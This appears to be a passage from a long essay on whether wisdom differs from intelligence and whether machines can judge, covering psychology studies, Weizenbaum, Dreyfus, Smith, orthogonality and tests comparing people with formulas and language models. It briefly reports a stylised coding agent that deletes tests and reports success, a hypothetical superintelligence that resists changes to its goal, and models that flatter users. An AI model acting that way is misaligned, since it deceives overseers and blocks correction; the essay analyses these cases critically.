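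An obvious weakness of all such scoring is that raters mark what people say about a problem, usually somebody else's. A person can discuss a stranger's marriage with great balance and still handle his own badly. Swartwood has a more basic doubt. He argues that wisdom is an ideal of how people ought to think and live, so no survey or experiment can by itself establish what it is. That seems right about the definition, but once researchers have settled on one for other reasons, they can still find out who reasons that way and when.

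### Intelligent people who reason badly

Scores for wise reasoning tend to correlate only weakly with scores on intelligence tests. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even a correlation of 0.3 would leave 91% of the variation in wisdom scores unexplained. Noise must weaken the correlation somewhat, since raters differ and people have off days. But there are also direct reasons to expect that some people will have intelligence without good judgement, or the reverse.

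The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that the tests measure how well people can reason when they set out to, but barely measure their tendency to do so. A puzzle he popularised shows the difference. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, because they do not know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she is not, married Jack is looking at her. Nearly everyone can follow this explanation, but most people do not try both possibilities without being prompted.

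Stanovich uses the term *dysrationalia* for the failure to think rationally despite adequate intelligence. People also judge evidence more favourably when it supports their own opinions, and he and his colleagues have found that this bias has very little to do with intelligence. More intelligent people can presumably defend their bias better.

Reasoning can also vary within one person. The biblical King Solomon was famous for judging other people's disputes, but he ran his own life badly. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) tested whether ordinary people have the same trouble. They recruited people in romantic relationships and randomly assigned them to imagine vividly that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Participants then answered questions designed to measure wise reasoning, including whether they recognised the limits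 of their knowledge, considered other perspectives and looked for a compromise. Those who imagined a friend's problem reasoned more wisely than those who imagined their own.

In a further experiment, Grossmann and Kross asked some participants to think about the situation from a distance, referring to themselves as "he" or "she" instead of "I". This gave them no new information about their relationship, but the gap between their reasoning about themselves and about a friend disappeared. The gap is therefore unlikely to be fully explained by people knowing less about a friend's relationship and so having good reason to be more humble about it. People in their sixties and seventies showed the same gap as people in their twenties and thirties.

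The experiments used imaginary betrayals and did not test what people would do after a real one. But they do suggest that wise reasoning depends partly on the perspective a person reasons from, since saying "she" instead of "I" does not raise anyone's IQ.

### Seven kinds of intractable problem

If wisdom is not intelligence, people must have some other use for it. In the version of their article that appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, Johnson and colleagues propose that people need wisdom for problems that analytic techniques cannot solve. The team includes the psychologist Grossmann and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. They call such problems intractable, and describe seven ways in which a problem can be so:

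- *Incommensurable*: no single scale measures the values in conflict, such as an inheritance and a sister's affection.
- *Transformative*: the outcome will change what the person wants, as having a child often does.
- *Radically uncertain*: nobody can list the possible outcomes, or give them probabilities that are not arbitrary.
- *Chaotic*: small errors at the start ruin the forecast, as with the weather.
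- *Non-stationary*: the underlying process keeps changing, so past patterns stop being a guide. Someone choosing a trade to last forty years has this problem.
- *Out-of-distribution*: the situation lies far beyond anything the person has met before.
- *Computationally explosive*: a method for finding the best answer exists, but it would take impossibly long, as with the hundred interdependent choices about power stations.

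Faster calculation directly relieves only the last of these. It cannot put an inheritance and a sister's affection on one scale.

People deal with such problems using what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, each of which produces a possible answer. Many are rules of thumb, such as avoiding the worst case. People also build a story about what caused a situation and how it will unfold, or use a formal procedure. But they have too many strategies, and the strategies conflict, as the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do.

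So people also need metacognitive strategies for managing their other strategies. They use these to get the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result is not absurd. Johnson and colleagues say that the metacognition important for wisdom mainly concerns one's own and other people's perspectives. It includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, seeking out and balancing other viewpoints, and deferring to people who know better.

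One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she does not understand. Her object-level strategies include trusting her own judgement, trusting someone else who knows about the case, and running a standard risk score. She first shows intellectual humility by recognising that her usual methods do not fit this patient. She then consults a colleague who knows the patient's history better. Before taking his advice, she considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes his knowledge less relevant. Nothing does, so she adopts his view, although she far outranks him. If he had recommended a drug that the patient was allergic to, a final check on the result should have stopped her from prescribing it.

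The account does not explain how Daphne judges when to be humble, which she has to do because a cardiologist who deferred to every junior doctor would be dangerous. A rule telling her to defer to whoever knows more would not settle it, because she would still have to decide who knows more about the things that matter in this case. Kant's regress therefore recurs at the metacognitive level. Johnson and colleagues suspect that people learn most object-level strategies from experience, but that metacognitive abilities are mainly evolved features of the human brain, a view close to Kant's idea of mother-wit. They offer this as a starting point and grant that culture and reflection play a part.

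The definition may also be too broad. Chess is computationally explosive, and a good player uses rules of thumb and monitors how well they are working, but few people would call that wisdom. Johnson and colleagues can exclude chess by distinguishing ordinary checking, on tasks with a clear right answer, from coordinating viewpoints in messy problems that involve other people's values. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that intractability alone does not identify the problems that call for wisdom.

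### The kind uncle and the crooked adviser

Suppose an uncle loves his nephew and keeps lending him money, which the nephew gambles away. The uncle wants nothing for himself, and each time he believes that this loan will be the last. Aristotle compared natural goodness without reason, which is what the uncle has, to a strong body that stumbles badly because it moves without sight. By Grimm's standard, the uncle lacks a strategy that works. In the terms of Johnson and colleagues, he never checks the outcome of the rule "help your family". Only the simplest humility theory could count him as wise, since he readily agrees that he does not know much about life. The other definitions give the right result, because the uncle has good ends but neither judgement nor wisdom.

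It is harder to say whether an adviser with bad aims can be wise. Whitcomb's example is Mephistopheles, the devil to whom Faust sells his soul. Mephistopheles knows which advice will lead Faust to a bad life, so presumably he also knows which advice would lead him to a good one. Whitcomb concludes that Mephistopheles is wise but evil. He adds that the devil was once an angel, and that it would be strange if he had lost his wisdom in the fall without losing any knowledge.

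Being able to give bad advice is weaker evidence of being able to give good advice than it seems. A saboteur can know which wire to cut without being able to build the engine, and there are usually many more ways to ruin a life than to make it go well. But the case does not have to involve a devil. A financial adviser who gives his own mother excellent advice may understand exactly what an elderly widow should do with her savings, and still sell her the product with the highest commission.

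Aristotle would call him merely clever, and Sternberg would say he is not wise because he does not serve the common good. Whitcomb would allow that he might be wise. The working definition of wisdom is good judgement about what is worth pursuing and how to live and act, and he has part of this because he judges the widow's interests correctly. If he thinks his commission is worth more than her old age, he misjudges what is worth pursuing. If he knows it is not and takes the money anyway, he fails in how he acts. He lacks wisdom in both cases, but he has much of what people seek from a wise person.

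Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that wisdom is more than metacognition and that most theories also include concern for others. They suggest that serving the common good may often be the best policy even for a selfish person, because people deal with the same partners repeatedly and care about their reputations. They also cite evidence that people who reason wisely are more cooperative. These incentives would restrain the adviser in a small town where everyone talks, but much less if his clients never meet each other or have nobody else to ask.

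The widow cannot easily find out which kind of adviser she has. A Berlin-style test would not help, because he could sincerely discuss a stranger's savings with humility, attention to circumstances and respect for different values. The transcript would not show what he does when he stands to earn a commission.

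## Arguments that machines lack judgement

The widow could at least assume that her adviser knew what it was like to need money and feel ashamed. Several writers argue that machines lack something of this kind and therefore cannot exercise judgement, however good their answers look. The writers disagree about what is missing.

### Deciding and choosing

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), created ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who answers mostly by turning the patient's remarks into questions. Angus (1979) explains in *Wisdom and Machines* that Weizenbaum picked this style of therapy because the patient would supply all the knowledge of the world that the conversation needed. People confided in the program anyway. In *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, an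 essay in Front Porch Republic, the headmaster Joshua Pauling recounts that some of Weizenbaum's colleagues asked to be alone with it, and that psychiatrists suggested using such programs with real patients.

Weizenbaum was appalled. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding from choosing. According to SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary from an American social science council, he held that deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgement. His case that machines cannot choose runs roughly as follows:

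- W1. A computer reaches its decisions by logic alone.
- W2. Choosing requires judgement, which draws on things people know only because they have human bodies and other people have treated them as human beings.
- W3. No computer has had such a life.
- W4. So a computer can decide but cannot choose.

*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the passage behind W1, in which Weizenbaum says that "judgment" is the wrong word for what a computer does, because its decision is a logical process "which could have only one outcome". Today's language models usually pick each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question in several ways. This randomness is little evidence of judgment, since a coin also lands at random and doesn't choose how it lands. But a decision can have only one possible outcome and still be a choice, as when a father who would never abandon his children chooses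 to stay with them.

The argument therefore depends mainly on W2 and W3. Weizenbaum's example was the knowledge in a caring touch, which a person can acquire only by "having a hand to say the very least". He thought that any description of it in symbols would lose something needed for some human purposes. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) insisted that this meant only that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to a certain range of human affairs, and that it set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become.

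John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", did not think that different experience prevents understanding. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) pointed to people who cannot see, hear or speak, yet form a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. Weizenbaum could answer that these people still have hands and that somebody brought them up. McCarthy's example shows that people need far less ordinary experience to understand the world than one might expect, but it does not show that they need none.

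Still, W2 is doubtful for many choices. A male judge can rule sensibly on a dispute about a birth, though he knows about giving birth only from testimony and books. Weizenbaum needed to say which choices depend on knowledge that nobody can put into words, but he said little about this apart from touch, respect and love. Angus made a similar complaint, that Weizenbaum described the defects of calculation well but gave no account of judgement that could replace it.

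Angus hints at one such argument. A schoolteacher says that nobody can add apples and oranges, yet anyone can add them after deciding to count them as pieces of fruit. Arithmetic cannot settle whether to count them that way, because that depends on what the total is for. This decision is a good small example of judgement, but it does not distinguish people from machines, because a language model has to do something similar whenever it turns a word problem into a sum.

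Weizenbaum knew that people often calculate when they ought to judge. He quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt on the officials who ran American policy in the Vietnam War, who "did not judge; they calculated". McCarthy replied that when someone feeds wrong assumptions into a computer and gets wrong answers, the fault lies in the assumptions, not in rationality. That is often true, but it does not cover another of Weizenbaum's stories, recounted in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam felt that a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. Every figure in their proposal could have been correct. Despite having human bodies and upbringings, they failed because they treated the question of whether to do something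 as a question of how to do it.

### What machines ought not to do

Weizenbaum cared more about a second claim, which does not depend on the first. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may get some of them right. "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks," he wrote (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Berry, 2023). *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) treats this moral claim as the subject of the whole book.

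Weizenbaum compared an autopilot with a system that interviews people at a psychiatric clinic and writes up their profiles, with charts and commentary. He thought engineers could build both, but that only the autopilot's job was appropriate for a machine.

He gave two reasons. The first was that nobody yet had a way to make computers wise, so people ought not yet to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This reason would no longer apply if somebody found a way. The second was that computers reach even correct decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This objection would be permanent, so it needs a separate argument.

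He objected to machine psychotherapy because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. He noted that lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" some mental disorders, and asked what patients lost in return. McCarthy answered that an operation which destroys essential parts of someone's personality is not a cure. McCarthy also asked whether it was immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, provided the researchers took medicine's usual precautions in testing its effectiveness and side effects.

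On McCarthy's approach, a damaged self-image is a side effect that researchers can look for, which addresses much of the worry about patients. But Weizenbaum also thought machine therapy would change what a whole culture believes people are. A trial comparing treated and untreated patients could not detect such a change, because both groups live in the same culture.

Pauling's essay cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, in which over half of American teenagers regularly used AI companions. Of these, 31% found talking to the companions at least as satisfying as talking to people. These figures show that many people like talking to machines, but not whether this preference helps them, which was Weizenbaum's question.

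Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, agreed with Joseph Weizenbaum that computers would make unsuitable judges and psychiatrists, but for a different reason. Kuipers (1976) argued in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* that professionals often need to share much of their clients' culture, and that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from any intelligent computer. He called this a technical reason, not a moral one. If he was right, the case against machine judges weakens as the gulf narrows. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has much more of its users' culture to draw on than any program had in 1976.

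### Know-how without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued against the idea that expert judgement consists of rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor specified. Later she also listens to the engine, and eventually she changes gear without thinking. The brothers thought that an expert who is asked for her rules can only recite the ones she learned as a beginner, which no longer describe what she does.

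They also had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own. This is decent evidence that he was not consciously working through rules or long lines of play, though it reveals little about what his brain was doing.

Dreyfus's argument, which he had begun to make in the 1960s, can be put like this:

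- D1. Expert judgement is a skill that people acquire by dealing with real situations through their bodies, and no set of rules captures it.
- D2. Computers can only follow rules that somebody has stated for them.
- D3. So computers cannot have expert judgement.

D2 described most AI research of the time fairly well. Programmers interviewed doctors or engineers, wrote down hundreds of rules, and found that the programs failed on cases the experts handled easily. But D2 is false of systems that learn from examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from records of expert games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat one of the world's best players. It found promising moves by combining search with a rapid overall assessment of the position, for which nobody had written rules. That assessment is much closer to the Dreyfus brothers' description of experts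 than to their description of computers.

In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus accepted that neural networks, the type of system to which language models belong, can learn without rules. He now questioned how they would apply what they had learned to new cases. Any set of examples resembles new cases in countless ways, and a learner has to pick out the resemblances that matter. He repeated a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to detect tanks in photographs of a forest. It had instead learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on one kind of day. Dreyfus argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, emotions and bodies, which make some resemblances stand out to them.

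Douglas Lenat, who was building a huge database of common sense, objected that a body could not be so important. He cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was born blind, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, but she was well read because people had read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, and a body that had an inside and an outside and could move around in the world. This is a fair reply, and Weizenbaum could give a similar one. But it requires so little of a body that it is unclear why having one should matter to judging a custody case.

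Language models pose a stronger challenge to Dreyfus's later position. They have no bodies, but a model trained to predict human writing can pick up much of people's sense of which resemblances matter, because that sense shapes nearly everything people write. GPT-6 Astra's success at working out the rules of unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with the view that finding what is relevant requires a human body.

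His first premise has held up better than his conclusion. Developers made progress largely by giving up on writing down experts' rules, as he had said they would have to. His argument about the body still holds for physical skills, and it fits the robot test, in which all nine models failed to get laundry into a washing machine. His warning about generalising is also still useful, because a system can do very well on cases like those it learned from and then go wrong on a new one in a way no person would, as the network in the tank story did.

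### Reckoning and judgement

On 5 October 1960 the United States' missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The officers who met to assess the threat did not believe it, because the system was new, there was no special crisis, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the moon rising. The system had worked as designed, but its designers had not thought of this possibility. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, used the incident in a 1985 paper on whether anyone can prove that a program is correct.

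The same concern underlies the distinction in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith calls what present machines do "reckoning". He reserves "judgement" for careful thought that its thinker holds answerable to the world. The argument is:

- R1. To judge, one must recognise that the world may differ from one's picture of it, and be ready to give up the picture if it does.
- R2. That requires caring whether the picture is right.
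- R3. Present machines do not care about anything.
- R4. So they reckon, however well, and do not judge.

Smith took the emphasis on caring partly from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn". Smith did not rule out that someone could build a machine that judges. He also thought that people have to learn judgement and often fail at it, so his argument does not imply that every person judges better than every machine.

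R1 is persuasive, but R2 is easier to challenge because machines now do a good deal of checking. A language model that writes software can run it, detect a crash, and test another explanation for the fault if its first one fails. It can also search for evidence against its own answer. If it does this reliably, including when the evidence is inconvenient, it is not clear what caring would add. The officers in 1960 presumably cared very much, but they avoided a disaster because they compared the radar report with other things they knew, and a machine could make that comparison too.

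A defender of Smith can reply that the machine is checking its work against a signal, not against the world. Chang gives a stylised example of a coding agent told to clean up a collection of software. It deletes the tests, which exist to show when the software is broken, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The collection is cleaner by the agent's own measure, but someone who cared about the software would have kept the tests even if they made it look worse.

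But people do this as well. A hospital manager under pressure to shorten waiting lists may take patients off them. The manager probably doesn't really care about the patients, but this suggests that caring, for the purposes of R2, depends on what someone keeps track of when the measure no longer matches reality. In that case R3 is a claim about conduct, and researchers can find out how far it holds for each new system. If caring is instead a feeling that could be absent while all the conduct stayed the same, R3 may well be true, but R2 becomes much harder to believe, because a machine without the feeling would still have noticed the moon.

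### Having something to lose

Weizenbaum ended his book by asking what it could mean to speak of risk, courage, trust or endurance in connection with machines. His question reflects what has become a common argument, that machines lack judgement because they don't bear the consequences of their decisions. A surgeon who operates badly has to live with the result, and a judge may have to face the family whose child she sent to the wrong home.

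- K1. Judgement requires that something be at stake for whoever judges.
- K2. Nothing is at stake for a machine, because it cannot suffer, die or bear blame.
- K3. So machines cannot judge.

The law seems to assume, contrary to K1, that a personal stake can impair judgement. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies before her has to withdraw from the case because she has something to lose. The experiments on Solomon's paradox also suggest this, since people reasoned more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own.

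The judge without shares is still a person who has been afraid and will one day die, so K1 needs only a small change. It should require a judge who has no stake in this case but has had a stake in something. There are three reasons to think so, and much of K1's appeal comes from treating them as one. She might need the experience to know what losing a child means, which returns to Weizenbaum's W2 and the male judge who rules on a birth. She might need a motive to take care. The people she rules on might also need someone to hold responsible.

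People need a motive to stay careful, such as fear of disgrace, because they get tired and bored. It is less obvious that a machine needs one. A pocket calculator rarely makes mistakes, though it takes no pride in its work. Deciding a custody case calls for a different sort of care, including the readiness to reconsider something that seems settled, but this too concerns what the machine does rather than why it does it.

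The argument from responsibility is the best of the three. In 1972, in another passage that Berry reproduces, Weizenbaum complained that no human being was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which left people with no basis for challenging it. Kuipers's remedy was that a human being must be responsible for anything a machine does until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. That is sensible, though a human signature is of little use if the person signing cannot tell whether the machine is right. But the rule is about who may hold an office, and is not evidence that machines make bad decisions. Countries exclude foreigners from some public offices for reasons of accountability, without suggesting that foreigners have bad judgement.

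K2 is less secure than it sounds because nobody knows how to establish whether a machine can suffer. Philosophers also disagree about whether that question has a clear answer for computational systems. Anyone who rests the whole case on K2 has to settle that dispute first.

### Turing on what machines will never do

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing listed things people said a machine would never do, such as be kind, tell right from wrong, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He noticed that people rarely gave any support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else. Those machines were poor evidence about machines in general, because many of their limits came from their very small memories.

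Weizenbaum agreed that it would be wrong to argue that computers cannot do something "entirely on the grounds of our present ignorance".

Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine to enjoy strawberries, but that a machine's inability to enjoy them might contribute to other limitations, such as the difficulty of a person and a machine being friends in the way that people are. This is a modest version of the argument from stakes, and more plausible than K3.

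Turing also considered an argument from rules. A driver has one rule to stop at a red light and another to go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights appear together. She might decide to stop, but that could cause further difficulty later. According to the argument, people are not machines because nobody can write rules for every eventuality. Turing replied that this confuses rules of conduct, which people can know and follow, with laws of behaviour, which describe what happens whether or not anyone knows them. Even if the driver has no rule for the broken light, what her brain does may still follow laws.

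The same objection can be made to anyone who uses Kant's regress of rules against machines. If no process that follows the laws of nature could stop the regress, brains could not stop it either, unless something in them escapes those laws. People do stop it, so a process that follows the laws of nature presumably can.

Turing added that laws of behaviour may be impossible to discover by observation. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number they had not tried.

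Dreyfus had a good answer to the objection about brains. A brain may obey only the laws of physics and chemistry, without any laws at a level a programmer could use, and nobody can simulate every molecule in a head. In 1972 this left AI researchers with a choice between rules of conduct, which didn't exist, and physics, which was out of reach. Learning from examples has since provided another way, because a network can acquire a skill without anyone knowing the rules or the physics. We don't yet know whether a network can acquire judgement, but the regress gives no reason to think it can't.

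### High intelligence with bad aims

The orthogonality thesis supports the contrast between intelligence and wisdom without assuming that machines lack any particular ability. Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In the standard illustration, a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

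Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Intelligence in this sense is useful for any goal but does not determine which goal its possessor has. Aristotle's clever bad man is intelligent in this sense. Bostrom says that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, because he allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a machine whose main goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

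The thesis is about what is possible, though people often read more into it. It does not imply that a superintelligence would probably have bad goals, and it is compatible with one that has excellent goals. Developers train models on human writing and people's ratings, which surely makes some goals more likely than others. But if the thesis is true, nobody can rely on a machine becoming good simply by becoming more intelligent.

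People who think that a highly intelligent machine would become good usually argue in two steps. First, they say that some things are worth pursuing and others are not, and that a good enough mind could find out which. Second, they say that anyone who fully understands that something is worth pursuing will want to pursue it. Socrates held a version of the second claim when he said that nobody does wrong willingly. The philosopher Peter Singer has compared reasoning to an escalator, because people may start reasoning to defend their own group's interests, then find that the same reasons apply to outsiders and reach conclusions they had not intended.

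Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). People who fear superintelligence say it could do everything the human mind can do. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and it would be odd if a machine that could outwit them at everything else could not do the same. A machine that can question its goals might reconsider one such as making paperclips.

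A machine might reconsider its goals, but it would need some standard to judge them by. If it judges the goal of making paperclips by how many paperclips will result, it will conclude that the goal is good. For the same reason, it would resist any change to that goal, much as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing. Chang uses Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens, as an example of wisdom about one's own future corruption. A machine with a terrible goal could likewise bind itself in advance so that nobody could later give it a better one.

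The second step is that understanding what is good makes one want it. The crooked adviser is a strong counterexample, since he knows what the widow needs and sells her the wrong product anyway. A Socratic would say that he doesn't fully understand what is good. But if only people who act well count as fully understanding, the claim is true by definition, and it doesn't assure us that a machine that passes every ethics exam will act well.

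Bostrom also has a fallback argument for readers who accept both steps. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This man may be irrational, and a fully rational being might see what morality demands. But he could still be a brilliant planner, and skill at planning is what makes a machine with bad goals dangerous.

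Chang's own defence of the distinction is weaker. He argues that intelligence does not imply wisdom, because if it did, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and he holds that it is true. But someone who believes that intelligence brings wisdom already rejects that thesis, so he assumes the point in dispute. He also notes that language models have become much more capable while still flattering their users and making things up. This is some evidence that wisdom does not automatically increase with intelligence at the levels reached so far, but it does not show what would happen at much higher levels. The flattery may also come from training on ratings by people who like to be agreed with.

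### Wise answers and a wise life

In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He added that the same is true of other people, but we politely assume that everyone thinks. He proposed instead to question the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student to find out whether she has understood something or learned it by heart.

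Turing was asking about a machine's performance and Jefferson about its experience, and "wisdom" covers both. Wise performance consists of giving good advice, noticing what matters in a case, admitting ignorance and doing all this again when the case changes. Tests can probe it, although a good transcript may not show how a system acts when it has something to gain. The experience includes having cared about things, lost some of them and answered for mistakes. A test can record only what a system says and does. A model trained on thousands of memoirs can describe grief very well, so its description is poor evidence of whether it has ever grieved.

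Dreyfus's argument implies that machines will perform worse than people, so he would be wrong if they came to rule on custody cases as well as the best judges, including cases unlike any on record. This would not prove Weizenbaum wrong, because he had already granted that a computer might reach correct decisions. Whether it would prove Smith wrong depends on whether caring is a matter of how one behaves.

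The kind of wisdom people need from a machine depends on what they want it for. A new widow may ask how to deal with the bank, and a good answer is just as useful even if the machine feels nothing. She may also want a letter from someone who is sorry that her husband is dead. A machine can write that letter, perhaps better than her friends can, but if it isn't sorry, she hasn't received what she wanted.

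## Human and machine judgement in tests

Researchers can give people and machines the same cases and compare their judgements, though they cannot test whether a machine feels sorry for someone. Psychologists began making such comparisons long before language models existed, testing human experts against formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

### Formulas against clinicians

Clinics and parole boards often have to predict whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. A clinician reads the file, usually talks to the person, and forms an impression. A clerk can instead use a formula, giving points for a few facts in the file and adding them up. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, reviewed both methods in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found between 16 and 20 studies comparing the two, depending on how strict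 the criteria were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

Later research supported him. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in only 6% to 16%, while the rest showed little difference. Formulas kept their advantage even over experienced clinicians, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material.

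The typical formula is a weighted sum:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*x*<sub>k</sub>.

Each *x* is a fact about the person, such as the number of earlier convictions, and each *w* is the weight given to that fact.

Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency, because it always gives the same facts the same score. A clinician may well rate the same file differently on a second reading. Suppose that her average rating of each file over many readings correlates with the outcome at *r*, and that her ratings from any two readings correlate at ρ. If the differences between readings are random, her ratings from a single reading correlate with the outcome at only *r*√ρ. With *r* at 0.5 and ρ at 0.64, that is 0.4. A formula that merely reproduced her average ratings would reach 0.5.

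Lewis Goldberg tested this idea in 1970, using the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell from personality tests which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and in most cases the formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The formula used no information about the patients that the clinician lacked, and only removed her inconsistency from one file to the next.

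People also tend to give too much weight to a vivid fact, whereas a statistician can set the weights from the outcomes of past cases. But Robyn Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even equal weights often predict better than experts, provided that someone has chosen sensible facts and knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. One of his examples estimated how happy a couple were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Choosing those two facts took some understanding of marriage. So people may still be needed to choose the facts, even if they are poor at combining them.

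Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A sociologist has an equation for how professors spend their evenings, and it gives a certain professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible sociologist would drop the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to affect the figures. Noticing that the usual rule no longer fits is an example of judgement, and is close to what Aristotle meant by equity.

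People see too many exceptions to a formula's predictions, so most of the skill in overriding it lies in leaving ordinary cases alone. Suppose a formula is right about 70 prisoners in 100, and a parole officer reverses its prediction for 20 who seem special to her. If those 20 are really like the rest, the formula was right about 14 of them and wrong about 6, so her changes reduce the total from 70 to 62. If she leaves 18 of those predictions alone and reverses only two, because she knows something decisive that the formula left out, the total rises to 72.

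Someone also has to decide how to act on a formula's estimate. A formula may put a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 30%, but a person still has to judge whether that is low enough for release.

### Feelings and advice

People can tell a language model about an unexpected fact, such as a broken leg, that a formula has no way to take into account. If the model uses such facts sensibly, people lose their clearest advantage over machines.

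Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published emotional intelligence tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran each test ten times on each model in December 2024 and January 2025, so even the newest of these models is old by the standards of the field. The models averaged 81%, while the people who took the tests when the designers first tried them out averaged 56%.

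In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, which is closer to everyday judgement, a colleague who is losing his job begins to cry ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The five options include listening to him at the risk of being late, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and cancelling it to start on the handover of his projects. The designers chose the correct option by applying a theory of conflict management that specifies which approach suits which circumstances. A rule therefore settles the answer, and someone who knows the theory well could score highly without much judgement.

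The human average is also a modest standard, since the designers had tried out two of the five tests on students alone, two on students and university staff, and one on paid online workers. Still, the result is hard to dismiss as memorization. Schlegel and her colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to write new items for each test, and 467 people then took both versions. The old and new versions were equally difficult, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.46.

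Usually no theory determines which advice is right. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the comment with the most votes, another well-liked comment, and replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The 161 raters worked as teachers, coaches or counsellors, or in human resources. Without knowing who had written what, each rater judged four replies to each of two posts, for example on whether the advice was likely to work, and then ranked the replies.

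The raters preferred both models' replies even to the top-voted comment. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except flattery, where GPT-5 did a little better. The difference between them in the rankings was not statistically significant. Raters liked the models' replies even though they could often tell that a machine had written them.

The raters may partly have been rewarding length. In 25 of the cases, Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top comments 113. They then had a model improve the human comments in two ways, and recruited 49 new raters to judge the results. When the model itself identified what was missing, the comments grew to an average of 317 words and came first in the overall ranking. When it followed suggestions from the earlier raters, they stayed at about 120 words and came last. The content changed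 along with the length, so these rankings are a reason to suspect that length mattered but don't establish it.

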